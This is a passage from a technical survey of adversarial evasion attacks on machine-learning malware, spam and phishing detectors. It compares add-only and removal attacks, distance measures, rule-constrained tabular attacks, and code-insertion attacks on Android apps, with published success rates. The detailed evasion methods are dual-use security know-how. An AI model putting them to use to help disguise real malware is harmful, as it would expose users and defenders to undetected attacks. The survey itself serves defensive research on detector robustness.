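| 200, 200 | 40% | 3.2% | 64% | 14.8 |
| 200, 10 | 40% | 5.8% | 35% | 17.8 |

Networks trained on a larger share of malware were generally harder to evade, with exceptions such as the one in the first row. But they also tended to flag more benign apps, so part of their advantage probably comes from labeling apps as malware more readily. Because the networks were not compared at the same false positive rate, it is hard to tell which design resists the attack best.

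Grosse and colleagues also trained networks on manifest features alone. The attacker could add any of these features, and the attack success rate rose from about 62% to as much as 99%. A detector that also uses features from the code has some evidence that this attacker cannot change.

*Adversarial examples for malware detection* (Grosse, Papernot and colleagues, 2017), a revised version of the work, reported success rates of 63% to 69%. One added line can change several features at once, so the researchers allowed only changes that a single line could make. Against two of their networks, the attack added the permission for changing audio settings to more than 80% of the malicious apps. A defender who noticed this pattern could probably counter it by retraining.

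### Four attacks on Windows programs

Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware*, applied the add-only rule to Windows programs. They used 22,761 binary features, each recording whether a program contains a call to a particular Windows function. They write the feasible set as:

S(x) = {x′ : x ∧ x′ = x}

The symbol ∧ produces a 1 only where both vectors have a 1, so the formula requires x′ to keep every feature of x. This is equivalent to x′ᵢ ≥ xᵢ for every feature i. The attacker can add or leave out each absent feature, so if k of the m features are present, there are 2ᵐ⁻ᵏ possible vectors. With three features, malware with the vector 100 can become 110, 101 or 111, or stay as it is. With 22,761 features, nobody could check every possibility.

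The researchers compared four attacks, each with 50 steps:

- Two attacks use relaxation. Each step moves every value by 0.02 in the direction that the gradient favours, so 50 steps can take a feature from 0 to 1. One attack then rounds with a fixed threshold, and the other draws a random threshold for each feature. Both restore any original feature that rounding has removed.
- "Bit gradient ascent" flips several features per step, choosing those whose gradient is at least as large as the root mean square, a type of average, over all features.
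- "Bit coordinate ascent" flips only the feature with the steepest gradient at each step.

Before any attack, an undefended neural network missed 8.1% of the malware. The two relaxation attacks, bit gradient ascent, and the greedy method of Grosse and colleagues each raised this to 99.7%, while bit coordinate ascent raised it to only 41.7%. These figures are shares of all malware, including the files the network missed before any attack. Al-Dujaili and colleagues did not limit the total number of additions, so the relaxation attacks could add thousands of calls to one program.

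The low result for bit coordinate ascent may come from the order in which it applies the add-only rule. According to the published formula, it first picks the steepest feature, even if that means removing an original one, and then restores any original feature it removed. A step that picks a removal therefore changes nothing, and the next step picks the same feature again. The greedy method avoids this problem because it considers only absent features.

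*Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) repeated the four attacks on a detector with 500 Drebin features. The relaxation attacks were again the most effective, and the type of rounding made little difference. This is consistent with the rounding example, because these attacks keep pushing values in the same direction until many are close to 0 or 1, where different types of rounding usually give the same result. The type of rounding matters more for attacks that minimize the change, which tend to stop at small fractions.

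### An attack designed for binary features

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025) argue that many defences looked strong because researchers had tested them with poorly adapted attacks. They used 23,196 Android apps from 2011 to 2018, about half of them malicious, and the 10,000 most frequent Drebin features left after excluding some easily changed ones, such as package names. Their white-box attacker could take up to 10,000 steps per app.

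They first improved the rounding with a method called prioritised binary rounding, which sorts the fractional changes by size, applies them in full one at a time, and stops as soon as the detector labels the app benign. In the example with four features at 0.4, it would add two and stop. The table shows the success rate of the Carlini-Wagner attack, a well-known image attack that looks for the smallest change, after each type of rounding.

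| Detector | Better of the two older rounding methods | Prioritised rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 49% | 100% |
| AT-rFGSM | 26% | 68% |
| AT-MaxMA | 37% | 65% |
| PAD-SMA | 8% | 37% |

AT-rFGSM is a network trained on malware altered by the random-rounding attack of Al-Dujaili and colleagues. AT-MaxMA and PAD-SMA are each trained on a mixture of attacks, and PAD-SMA adds a second model to detect signs of alteration.

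The researchers then designed a new attack, σ-binary, that tries to keep the number of flips low throughout the search. An exact count of flips jumps from one whole number to the next and has no useful gradient, so the attack uses a smooth approximation:

approximate Hamming distance = sum of δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ)

Here δᵢ is the change to feature i, and σ is a small positive number. If σ is 0.01, a full flip counts as 0.99, a change of 0.4 as 0.94, and a change of 0.01 as only 0.01. Setting four features to 0.4 therefore counts as almost four flips and adding two in full as about two, which favours a few complete changes over many partial ones. The attack rounds its answer after each step and keeps the successful binary vector with the fewest flips.

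The next table shows how often σ-binary succeeded within 10 flips, within 50, and with no limit. The row for added checks covers four detectors (KDE, DLA, DNN⁺ and ICNN) that combine an ordinary network with a second model meant to detect altered inputs.

| Detector | FPR | Up to 10 flips | Up to 50 flips | No limit | Median flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 3.1% | 95% | 100% | 100% | 4 |
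| Four networks with added checks | 4.3% to 10.6% | 91% to 97% | 100% | 100% | 4 |
| AT-rFGSM | 6.5% | 51% | 92% | 99% | 10 |
| AT-MaxMA | 9.6% | 23% | 65% | 97% | 30 |
| PAD-SMA | 10.4% | 36% | 90% | 95% | 13 |

Adding a second model made almost no difference against an attacker who knew about it, unless the developers had also trained the detector on altered malware. AT-MaxMA was the best defence against attacks that flipped up to 50 features, while PAD-SMA was slightly better when the number of flips was unlimited.

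The clearest reversal was for PAD-SMA. In an earlier evaluation, its accuracy stayed above 83.45% against 15 gradient attacks with no limit on changes, which implies an attack success rate below 16.55%. The new attack succeeded 94.56% of the time. Two other attacks also exceeded the earlier rate, which shows that the earlier tests were too weak. An older gradient attack succeeded 80% of the time when given more steps, settings tuned to each detector and prioritised rounding. An attack that imitates benign apps and uses no gradients succeeded 67% of the time.

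The result for AT-rFGSM also casts doubt on earlier evidence from Al-Dujaili and colleagues, whose network trained this way missed at most 35% of the malware under any of their attacks. It does not directly refute that evidence, because they tested Windows programs and Jafari and Shameli-Sendi tested Android apps.

These success rates assume a very well-informed attacker. When the attacker did not know that PAD-SMA had a second model, σ-binary succeeded only 3.3% of the time. But the test favours the defences in other respects. A false positive rate of 10.4% would produce about 104,000 false alarms in the company's stream of a million files, so the company would have to raise the threshold, which would make evasion easier.

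The attack also changes feature vectors rather than the apps themselves. It keeps each feature between a lower and an upper bound. These bounds can express whether a feature is add-only, removable or fixed, but not how features depend on each other. Herzog and colleagues describe the success of such attacks as a theoretical upper bound, because an arbitrary vector may not correspond to a working app. However, it is an upper bound only if the search finds every possible evasion.

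### Can attackers remove features too?

The add-only rule is still common. Herzog and colleagues use it in their 2026 study, although they acknowledge that attackers can also remove or disguise features. In *Quantifying the Impact of Adversarial Evasion Attacks* (2017), Abaid, Kaafar and Jha considered which types of Drebin feature an attacker could hide from static analysis without breaking the app.

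| Type of feature | Removable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | No | Android requires the app to declare them |
| Hardware | No | Android requires the app to declare it |
| System events the app listens for | No | The events have standard names |
| Function calls | Yes | The app can disguise a function's name until it runs |
| Component names | Yes | The developer can rename components |
| Network addresses | Yes | The app can disguise an address until it runs |

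The removable types make up about 97% of all Drebin features, by the counts that Grosse and colleagues give for each type. This share overstates the attacker's freedom, because most component names and addresses hardly affect the score. FakeInstaller, a malware family that sends premium-rate texts, gives a better idea of that freedom. Two of its five highest-weighted features are function calls, which an attacker could disguise, and these account for 46% of what the five add to its score. The other three are permissions and hardware, which are not always fixed either, since malware could drop a permission it requests but never uses.

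Abaid and colleagues simulated attackers who could both add and remove features. They rebuilt Drebin and tested 1,010 malicious apps that their copy detected. An attacker who knew the training data, the features and the algorithm reduced the detection rate from 100% to 0% with fewer than 25 changes per app. An attacker who knew none of these reduced it to 12%. They edited only feature vectors, except for one real app that they modified as a demonstration. They describe their results with unrestricted feature removal as a theoretical limit.

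Against an undefended detector, though, attackers may not need to remove features. *Android HIV* (2018) reduced Drebin's detection rate from 97% to 0% by inserting a small amount of code into apps. Grosse and colleagues therefore probably had lower success rates more because they allowed only 20 changes, all to manifest features, than because they banned removal.

Ignoring removal is a bigger problem when a defence assumes that attackers can only add features. If no addition can lower a detector's score, an add-only attack will always fail, but an attacker who disguises a suspicious function call may still succeed. The six-feature detector is safe from additions but fails after three flips if the attacker can also remove features.

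The rule fits spam even less well, because a spammer can remove a suspicious word by misspelling it or, as Li and Vorobeychik point out, by using a synonym. Herzog and colleagues note that, outside Android, attackers also delete content from files, rename the sections of Windows programs and pack the programs (compress or encrypt them). Packing can hide a program's imported functions from static analysis, but it also raises the file's entropy, so a detector that measures entropy may still detect the change.

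## Measuring change when features are partly binary and partly real-valued

Packing a program changes both its binary features and real-valued ones such as entropy, so counting flipped bits or limiting entropy alone accounts for only part of the change. Researchers who simulate attacks on mixed feature vectors such as EMBER's therefore need a measure of change that covers both types.

Most borrow one from image research. Let δ be the change to the vector, x′ − x, so that δᵢ is the change to feature i. A norm condenses δ into a single size, and the attacker may make any change whose size is at most a budget, ε. Two norms are common:

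- The maximum norm is the largest |δᵢ|, so every feature has the same limit.
- The Euclidean norm is √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²), so all features draw on one budget.

Both work tolerably for images, where every feature is the brightness of a pixel on the same scale.

### Why one limit fits badly

Suppose a researcher scales every feature to lie between 0 and 1, and file sizes run from almost nothing to 100 megabytes. Under the maximum norm with a budget of 0.3, a 1-megabyte program can grow to 31 megabytes, but no binary feature can flip, because a change from 0 to 0.3 rounds back to 0. Once the budget passes 0.5, rounding can flip any binary feature, and the attacker can flip all of them at once because the budget applies to each feature separately. With a budget of 1, every real-valued feature can also take any value in its range.

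The Euclidean norm limits the total change, but it counts flipping one binary feature the same as moving a real-valued feature across its entire range. For example, adding one line to an app's manifest would count as much as adding 100 megabytes to a file.

Another common method is standardising, which divides each feature by its standard deviation in the training data. If a fraction p of the training files have a property, the standard deviation of its bit is √(p(1 − p)), so flipping that bit counts as a change of 1/√(p(1 − p)).

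| Share of files with the property | Standard deviation of the bit | Size of one flip after standardising |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 2 |
| 10% | 0.30 | 3.3 |
| 1% | 0.10 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 0.03 | 32 |

A Euclidean budget of 3 would let the attacker flip two bits from the first row but none from the others. In Drebin, where the average app has 48 of 545,333 features, flipping a feature of average frequency would count as a change of about 107 standard deviations. Yet adding a rare permission takes one line in the manifest, the same as adding a common one. File size can have the opposite problem, because a few enormous files inflate its standard deviation and make a large increase look small.

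### One edit changes many features

Norms also measure change as if an attacker could alter each feature independently. The Windows program whose record Anderson and Roth printed has 33,334 bytes, 41 imported functions and 170 readable strings. Suppose an attacker adds one imported function and the file grows by, say, 100 bytes. The entry for that function usually goes from 0 to 1. The import count rises to 42, the string count to 171 because the function's name is a readable string, and the size to 33,434 bytes.

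The edit also affects the 256 entries that give each byte value's share of the file:

new share of a byte value = (old count + number added) / (old size + 100)

When the attacker adds bytes to the file, the shares of the byte values that were not added fall, because all 256 shares must sum to 1. One small edit therefore changes more than 250 features, and no real file has a vector in which only the import bit has changed.

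Email features have similar dependencies. Suppose a message contains 400 letters, 80 of them capitals, and a spammer adds ordinary words totalling 100 lower-case letters. The bits for those words go from 0 to 1, the message gets longer, and the share of capitals falls from 20% to 16%. If a higher share of capitals raises the spam score, a test that only flips the word bits underestimates the attack's effect. With the Windows program, such a test could instead overestimate the effect, since a larger file or a longer import list might raise the detector's score.

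### Five ways to limit a mixed change

A weighted norm gives each feature its own weight, wᵢ:

√((w₁δ₁)² + (w₂δ₂)² + … + (wₙδₙ)²) ≤ ε

If only feature i changes, it can move by at most ε/wᵢ. The weights can correct for scale, but researchers disagree about what else they should represent. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) describes LowProFool, an attack that gives the most weight to features closely correlated with the verdict, since a person checking the data is likely to look at those. A malware author has little reason to avoid changing them, because nobody reads a program's feature vector and such changes may be the quickest way past the detector.

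The Mahalanobis distance also takes account of how features vary together:

√(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ) ≤ ε

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of features rises and falls together. Suppose file size and the number of strings are both standardised and have a correlation of 0.9. Raising both by 1 gives a Mahalanobis distance of 1.03, whereas raising one and lowering the other gives 4.47. The Euclidean distance is 1.41 in both cases. But if features are uncorrelated, the Mahalanobis distance is the same as the Euclidean distance between standardised features, so flipping a rare bit still counts as too large a change. The Mahalanobis distance also can't be calculated directly when features follow an exact rule. For example, when 256 shares always sum to 1, any one of them follows from the rest, and the matrix has no inverse. The researcher has to leave one share out or alter the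 matrix slightly.

Separate budgets avoid having to convert bits into quantities:

number of flipped bits ≤ k, and |δⱼ| ≤ εⱼ for every real-valued feature j

Binary and real-valued features can have separate limits, so changes to one type don't count toward the limit for the other. For example, an attacker might be allowed to flip up to ten binary features and up to double the file size. These limits still don't account for dependencies between features.

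A fourth option is to price every change in money, which extends the cost function of Lowd and Meek to changes of any kind:

total price of the changes ≤ the attacker's budget

According to *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024), Kireev and colleagues proposed weighing the cost of changing each feature against the benefit. The cost can depend on whether the feature increases or decreases. A spammer on a social network may have to pay for extra followers but can lose them for free. However, one edit affects many features. Adding an imported function is a single edit, yet a sum over features would count it several times, in the bit for that function, the number of imports, the extra string and the byte frequencies. It is therefore more accurate to measure change by edit than by feature, provided the researcher knows which edits are possible.

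The fifth option keeps a norm but adds explicit rules that every altered vector must obey. It requires the most knowledge of the data. Simonetto and colleagues built their attack on this option, while Erdemir and colleagues tested how much a defender can gain without writing such rules.

### Learning the limit from the data

Erdemir and colleagues replace the usual limit on δ with a limit on a transformed version of it:

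‖Ωδ‖ ≤ ε

Ω is a matrix that stretches some directions of change and shrinks others. If Ω is the identity matrix, which leaves δ as it is, the limit is the ordinary uniform one. They tried four other kinds of Ω:

- Correlation weights are proportional to 1/|ρᵢ|, where ρᵢ is the correlation between feature i and the label. A feature with a correlation of 0.5 can move five times as far as one with a correlation of 0.1.
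- Shapley weights work the same way but use Shapley values, which estimate how much each feature contributes to the model's output.
- A mask allows changes only to features that the defender expects attackers to alter.
- Mahalanobis matrices satisfy ΩᵀΩ = Σ⁻¹. The researchers calculated Σ either from all the training data or from the benign class alone.

The correlation weights are the reverse of LowProFool's, since they give the attacker most freedom on the features that matter most to the verdict.

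Erdemir and colleagues used these limits for adversarial training, in which the model learns from malicious examples altered to evade it. They repeatedly moved each vector in the direction that fooled the network most, and scaled the change down whenever it exceeded the limit. They altered 90% of the malicious examples and none of the benign ones. To compare the methods fairly, they chose each ε so that the changes had about the same average Euclidean size.

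The main test used real Windows files. It measured how well networks trained on EMBER detected 9,000 malicious files that had been altered by adding bytes, benign text or a new section, without changing the program's core function. The table shows the percentage of altered files that each network still detected. The undefended network detected 73%.

| Average size of changes in training | Uniform limit | Correlation weights | Mahalanobis, benign data | Mask |
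|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 82.7% | 85.3% | 85.4% | 85.3% |
| 6.7 | 86.3% | 88.2% | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| 11 | 89.3% | 90.0% | 90.9% | 92.9% |
| 18 | 90.2% | 90.5% | 90.7% | 94.8% |
| 25 | 88.4% | 89.7% | 89.0% | 95.8% |

Every alternative beat the uniform limit, but the limits learned from data did so by only 0.3 to 2.7 percentage points, and at a size of 18 their gain was no larger than the variation between training runs. The mask gained up to 7.4 points, so knowing which features the attacker would change helped more than any statistic calculated from the data. Erdemir and colleagues describe the mask as a best case because they chose it after seeing that the attacks affected only the two byte histograms and the section information.

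Those three groups consist mostly of measured quantities. The attacks did not change the import features, so this test provides little evidence about how well the method handles binary features. The researchers also prepared the altered files in advance, to fool the undefended network, a network with adversarial training, or EMBER's decision trees. An attacker who targeted each defended network directly would probably have done better. Accuracy on unaltered files fell slightly, from 96.6% to about 95%, but the results do not include an FPR, so a company could not tell how many extra false alarms to expect.

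A second security test used malicious PDF documents, described by 135 features. The attack could add, remove and swap objects inside a document. An undefended network detected 11.1% of the altered files. Detection rose to 87.4% after training with a uniform limit and to 92.9% with the Mahalanobis limit based on benign data. Accuracy on unaltered files fell from 99.5% to just under 98% with either limit.

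The third security dataset contains Twitter accounts, about half of them spammers, described by 31 numeric features. The attack changed only the feature vectors. The undefended network detected 17.5% of the altered accounts. At a training size of 0.3, the uniform limit raised this to 58.3% and the better Mahalanobis limit to 69.4%. At 0.7, the differences almost disappeared, and the Mahalanobis limit from benign data did slightly worse than the uniform one. Erdemir and colleagues treated every feature as continuous, although 14 of them are whole numbers. The features include the numbers of followers and followed accounts and the ratio between them, but the method doesn't force the ratio to match the counts, so some altered vectors may describe impossible accounts.

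The remaining dataset, which is unrelated to security, describes 1,000 German credit applicants, 300 of them bad risks. The gains over a uniform limit were at most 2.6 points. Training with correlation weights was never clearly the best defence against the LowProFool attack, which surprised the researchers. One possible reason is that these weights favour changes to the features LowProFool is designed to avoid. The undefended network's accuracy was 69.7%, about the same as calling every applicant in the dataset a good risk, so this test provides little evidence either way.

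### Certified limits and the Gaussian assumption

Erdemir and colleagues also adapted two methods of certification, which proves that no change within a given limit can alter a verdict. One method calculates the lowest and highest values each unit in a network could take for any change to the input within the limit, then uses them to derive a worst-case score. If the item would still count as malicious at that score, the method certifies the verdict. The table shows the share of 1,000 spammer accounts that this method certified with ε at 0.3.

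| Limit used in training | Certified within the uniform limit | Certified within the Mahalanobis limit |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 34.7% | 80.2% |
| Mahalanobis, benign data | 43.0% | 81.3% |

The difference between the rows is the benefit of training, which is 8 points under one limit and 1 point under the other. The difference between the columns is much larger but harder to interpret, because they cover different sets of changes. Erdemir and colleagues take it as evidence that non-uniform limits give better certification, but the Mahalanobis limit may simply rule out many of the changes that would have fooled the network.

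The second method, randomised smoothing, takes a vote over noisy copies of an item, much as the certified models in EXE-Bench do. With uniform noise it certified 51.0% of accounts for the uniformly trained network and 61.8% for the Mahalanobis one. With noise shaped like the benign data, the figures were 66.5% and 90.1%.

For a mixed vector, a certificate of either kind remains valid if the limit includes impossible vectors, such as one with a bit at 0.3, because it covers the possible ones too. However, it does not cover feasible changes outside the limit. Flipping a single bit changes its standardised value by at least 2, so a certificate for a limit of 0.3 on each feature would not cover even one flip.

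To justify the Mahalanobis distance, Erdemir and colleagues prove a theorem about "consistency", meaning how probable an altered example is under a model of the data. They assume that the data follow a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve extended to many dimensions. The logarithm of the probability density is then

constant − ½ δᵀΣ⁻¹δ

so a change with a smaller Mahalanobis distance is more probable. Binary features do not follow a bell curve. If half of all files have a certain property, a Gaussian fitted to that bit has its peak at 0.5, a value that no file can have. The formula also depends only on the change, so it gives the same answer whether the original item was typical or bizarre. The researchers acknowledge the Gaussian assumption. Their results on real files don't depend on the theorem, but the theorem gives no assurance that a mixed vector within the limit is realistic.

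### Attacks that follow explicit rules

Simonetto and colleagues let the researcher specify what makes a vector possible. An altered vector must stay within a Euclidean budget and obey four kinds of rule: which features the attacker can't change; the minimum and maximum value of each feature; whether a feature is continuous, a whole number or a category; and how features relate to one another. Web addresses have relationships such as that the host name cannot be longer than the whole address, and that an address containing "http" must contain at least one slash.

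Their attack first uses gradients. It converts each rule into a penalty, which is zero if the vector obeys the rule and grows as the vector moves further from obeying it. For the rule that a cannot exceed b, the penalty could be the larger of 0 and a − b. The attack then tries to maximise:

classification error − sum of penalties

After each step, a repair operation recalculates any feature that other features determine exactly. In the EMBER example, it could set the last byte share to 1 minus the sum of the other 255. The attack runs once from the original vector and once from a random point nearby, halving its step size when progress stalls. If both runs fail, it switches to a slower genetic search, which combines and mutates a population of altered vectors and favours those that the model misclassifies, that stay close to the original and that break few rules.

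Simonetto and colleagues tested five neural network designs for tabular data (data arranged in rows and columns). Two of their four datasets concern security, one covering phishing addresses and the other network traffic from botnets (groups of hijacked computers). The next table gives TPRs for some of the undefended models on those two datasets. The simulated attacker could move each vector a Euclidean distance of at most 0.5, and any vector that broke a rule counted as a failed attack.

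| Data and model | No attack | LowProFool | New gradient attack | Gradient attack, then search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, TabTransformer | 93.6% | 93.6% | 10.9% | 8.9% |
| Phishing, STG | 93.3% | 93.3% | 72.6% | 58.0% |
| Botnet, TabNet | 96.1% | 96.1% | 96.1% | 0.0% |
| Botnet, VIME | 95.1% | 95.1% | 95.1% | 40.8% |
| Botnet, TabTransformer | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% |

LowProFool, which treats every feature as continuous and ignores relationships between features, succeeded on only three items across all four datasets. A developer who relied on it would have concluded that all the models were safe. The gradient attack also failed completely on the botnet data, which has 360 rules, while the search attack succeeded against some models. With ten times as many search steps, the true positive rate of two botnet models, including VIME, fell to zero. The TabTransformer model still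 withstood the attack, though a better search might defeat it.

The other two datasets cover loan applications and intensive-care patients rather than security. The full attack reduced one model's accuracy on bad loans from 68.3% to zero, and another model's accuracy on patients who died from 79.7% to 5.3%.

### Benchmarks for mixed data

The same researchers extended these tests to more than 200 models in *Tabular Bench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024), adding a malware dataset and various defences.

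| Data | Security data? | Features | Rules linking features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing addresses | Yes | 63 | 14 |
| Botnet traffic | Yes | 756 | 360 |
| Windows malware | Yes | 24,222 | 7 |
| Loans | No | 28 | 9 |
| Intensive care | No | 186 | 31 |

One study found that, among models without adversarial training, resistance to attacks that obey the rules was unrelated to resistance to attacks that ignore them. Choosing a model by its results against attacks that ignore the rules could therefore mean choosing one that is weak against attacks that obey them.

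The malware attack in the benchmark may have been too weak to show how vulnerable the models are. None of the five undefended models lost more than two percentage points of its TPR, and Simonetto and colleagues call all of them completely robust and leave malware out of their later experiments on defences. But when Erdemir and colleagues altered 1,000 real files to fool their own undefended EMBER network, 832 succeeded, though the two teams used different data and models. Simonetto and colleagues describe their malware dataset as hard to attack, because each rule involves most of its thousands of features. The attack's budget of 0.5 may also matter. If the features run from 0 to 1, adding a single imported function requires a distance of 1, which is twice that budget.

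False alarms complicate the phishing results. The benchmark reports each model's precision and recall, and half of the addresses are phishing, so readers can calculate each model's false positive rate.

| Phishing model | FPR, ordinary training | FPR, adversarial training | TPR under attack, ordinary training | TPR under attack, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 6% | 8% | 9% | 57% |
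| STG | 9% | 22% | 58% | 90% |
| TabNet | 5% | 59% | 11% | 92% |

After adversarial training, TabNet flags more than half of all legitimate addresses, so although it seems to benefit most from the training, TabTransformer's smaller improvement is more useful in practice. A comparison at a fixed false positive rate would have made this obvious.

In their benchmark, He and colleagues focus instead on whether an altered row of data would look suspicious to a person. They compare five attacks on four kinds of model and eleven datasets, some purely numerical and some mixed. Besides the success rate, they measure how far the row moved (proximity), how many features changed (sparsity), how unusual the new row is relative to the rest of the data (deviation), and sensitivity. Their examples come from fields such as finance, where a bank employee might read the altered application, and healthcare.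 For malware, whether the program still runs matters more than whether its vector looks ordinary. Simonetto and colleagues note that, even for loans, nobody has checked such measures against human judgement.

How a benchmark counts impossible vectors can also reverse its conclusion. Silva and colleagues tested an ensemble of decision trees that classifies network traffic using two numerical features and two categorical ones, the protocol and the connection state. They took the 737 of 1,000 samples that the model classified as attack traffic and tried to make them look benign. They measured each change by adding the Euclidean distance for the numerical features to the Hamming distance for the categorical ones. Changes beyond a distance of about 4, equivalent to switching both categories, count for less in the adjusted results.

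| Attack | Median distance | Success rate | Adjusted success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump, ignoring feature types | 145.6 | 100% | 0.14% |
| HopSkipJump, rounded to valid values | 4.0 | 48.3% | 48.3% |
| A2PM, suited to tabular data | 2.0 | 84.5% | 84.5% |

When run without constraints, HopSkipJump, a black-box attack designed for images, gave connection-state features that should be 0 or 1 values as high as 247,739. The adjusted figure of 0.14% means that each success with impossible feature values counts for 0.14% of a real one, not that one attack in 700 would work.

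Silva and colleagues combine such results into a robustness score from 0 to 100, based on the strongest attack for each goal. The model scored 13 against attacks suited to tabular data but 73 against unconstrained attacks, because the adjustment removed almost all of the unconstrained attacks' successes. Those attacks made the model look defenceless before the adjustment and safe after it. Neither result measures how well the model would withstand an attacker limited to possible changes.

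Even the constrained attacks may not meet that standard, because the tool does not check whether the two categories are compatible. An altered sample could pair a protocol with a connection state that the protocol does not have. Silva and colleagues suggest adding rules for such dependencies in future work.

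## From an altered vector to a working program or readable message

Explicit rules exclude some impossible vectors, but an attacker still has to turn a vector that obeys them into a real file or message. A feature extractor can't do this, because it only converts files and messages into vectors. Researchers call the task of finding a real object with a chosen vector the inverse-mapping problem.

Some vectors fit many objects. The Ling-Spam filter ignores word order, so a vector with ones for "send", "money" and "free" fits countless messages, as well as jumbles of words that nobody would read. Other vectors fit no object, such as one in which the 256 byte shares add up to 1.2. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) describes the extractor formally as neither injective (two objects can share a vector) nor surjective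 (some vectors have no object).

An altered vector is easier to turn into an image, because the new pixel values are the new picture. If a neural network computes further features from the pixels, the attacker can trace the gradient back through the network to see which pixels to change. But no gradient leads from an app feature such as "requests permission to send texts" back to the app's files. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) make the same point about Windows programs in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*.

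An attacker therefore has to search among real objects. Pierazzi and colleagues distinguish two main ways to search. In a gradient-driven search, the attacker works out the ideal change to the vector and looks for a change to the real object that comes close to it. In a problem-driven search, the attacker starts with random changes to the object and learns from the results which ones help.

### What a real attack has to satisfy

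Pierazzi and colleagues list four constraints on the altered object:

- Available transformations are the changes that the attacker can make automatically, such as adding code but not deleting it. They depend on who the attacker is. Gimenez and colleagues point out that removing an imported function requires the source code, which someone who buys malware as a service may not have.
- Preserved semantics means that the object still does what the attacker needs. No method can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave identically, so researchers run both versions through a set of tests and compare the results.
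- Plausibility means that the object looks genuine to a person who inspects it.
- Robustness to preprocessing means that the change survives any routine clean-up before classification. For example, software can strip unused code from a program or filter noise out of a recording.

An extended version of the paper (Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fourth constraint with "absent artifacts", which means the attack should leave no telltale traces.

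Several earlier attacks fail at least one of these tests. Grosse and colleagues added lines to an app's manifest, but a defender could find and ignore permissions that the code never uses. A defender could similarly counter attacks that append bytes to a Windows file by removing the surplus bytes. Pierazzi and colleagues describe an earlier Android attack that transplanted code but broke most of the apps it altered.

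Researchers disagree about how much plausibility matters for malware. Gimenez and colleagues argue that victims never look at a program's bytes, so an attacker can change as many as they like. But an analyst may look at them, and Pierazzi and colleagues note that antivirus companies often classify files as malicious simply for being packed or obfuscated.

### Side effects that cancel the gain

To add a function call that is typical of benign apps, an attacker also has to supply valid inputs for the call and include the code it depends on, and these bring features of their own. Pierazzi and colleagues call them side-effect features and write the new vector as:

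φ(z′) = x + δ + η

Here φ is the feature extractor, z′ is the altered object, x is the original vector, δ is the intended change, and η is the side effects.

Suppose a linear detector flags any app that scores above 2, and a malicious app scores 2.6. (All the numbers are invented.) The attacker wants to add a map display, which has a weight of −1 and would lower the score to 1.6. But the map code needs internet permission (weight +0.7) and checks the network state (weight +0.3). These side effects add 1 to the score, so the real app still scores 2.6 and the detector still flags it.

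Suppose a second malicious app also scores 2.6 but already has permission to use the internet. Adding the same code changes only the other two features, so the score falls to 1.9 and the app gets past the detector. The same code can therefore have different side effects in different programs.

Side effects are harder to handle than the linked features in earlier examples, whose links a researcher can write down in advance. The side effects of inserting code depend on the code and on the program that receives it, and Pierazzi and colleagues consider it generally infeasible to calculate their exact impact beforehand. Side effects can raise or lower the score. However, if the attacker has already found the most benign-looking vector that the feature-space rules allow, turning it into a real object can only leave the score unchanged or make it worse for the attacker.

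### Benign code inside Android malware

Pierazzi and colleagues tested how much the four constraints limit a white-box attacker. They copied pieces of working code from benign apps into malicious ones. The added code never ran, so the malware behaved as before, but a static detector still counted the code's features. The researchers also made it hard for automatic tools to recognise that the code was unused.

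The researchers first estimated the side effects of each piece of code by inserting it into an almost empty app and recording the features that appeared. They discarded any piece that looked malicious overall. Early trials added a conspicuous number of permissions, so the final attack allowed each piece to add at most one permission, which could not be one that Android classifies as dangerous.

The researchers attacked Drebin and SEC-SVM. SEC-SVM limits the size of every weight so that an attacker needs more benign features to evade it. They used about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, 10% of them malicious. They mixed the dates in the training and test sets so they could tell whether an app evaded detection because of the attack or because it was a new kind of malware.

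The experiments included a low-confidence attack, which stops as soon as the detector labels the app benign, and a high-confidence attack, which continues until the app's score is similar to those of many ordinary benign apps.

| Detector | Test malware detected before the attack | Altered without software errors, low confidence | Altered without software errors, high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
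| Drebin | 5,330 of 5,952 | 89.5% | 85.0% |
| SEC-SVM | 4,108 of 5,952 | 80.4% | 73.3% |

Every app that the software altered without an error evaded its detector, so Pierazzi and colleagues report a success rate of 100%. They leave out the other apps because bugs in a program-analysis tool, not the detectors, caused the errors. The table gives the success rates with these errors counted as failures. Inserting the code took less than 100 seconds for most apps and never more than about 33 minutes.

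SEC-SVM forced the attacker to add more features, as its designers intended. But one piece of code can add many features at once, and the apps altered to evade SEC-SVM had similar overall statistics to those altered to evade Drebin. Counting changed features therefore overestimated how much work the defence creates for an attacker.

The evidence that the altered apps were realistic is good but incomplete. The researchers installed and started them on a simulated phone but could not explore everything each app might do. To assess plausibility, they relied on real code and on statistics that mostly stayed within the normal range for benign apps, rather than on analysts' judgement. The comparison between the detectors is also limited, because the researchers did not match the detectors' false positive rates and SEC-SVM missed 31% of the malware before the attack.

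### Are attacks on vectors a worst case?

Pierazzi and colleagues prove a version of Herzog and colleagues' claim that attacks on feature vectors set an upper bound on real attacks. Their first theorem is that a real attack can evade the detector only if some vector permitted by the feature-space rules also evades it. If a defender could prove that no permitted vector evades the detector, no real file could evade it either.

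By their second theorem, an attacker who knows how to produce every permitted change to the vector in a working object can turn any evasive vector into a real evasion. This condition holds for images, where an attacker can set each pixel independently, but seldom for programs.

The first theorem assumes that the feature-space rules allow everything a real attacker can do, but many common rules do not. A limit of 20 additions, a ban on removal or a small limit on Euclidean distance may exclude files that an attacker could easily make. Tests under such rules may underestimate real attacks, even if the search finds the strongest attack the rules allow.

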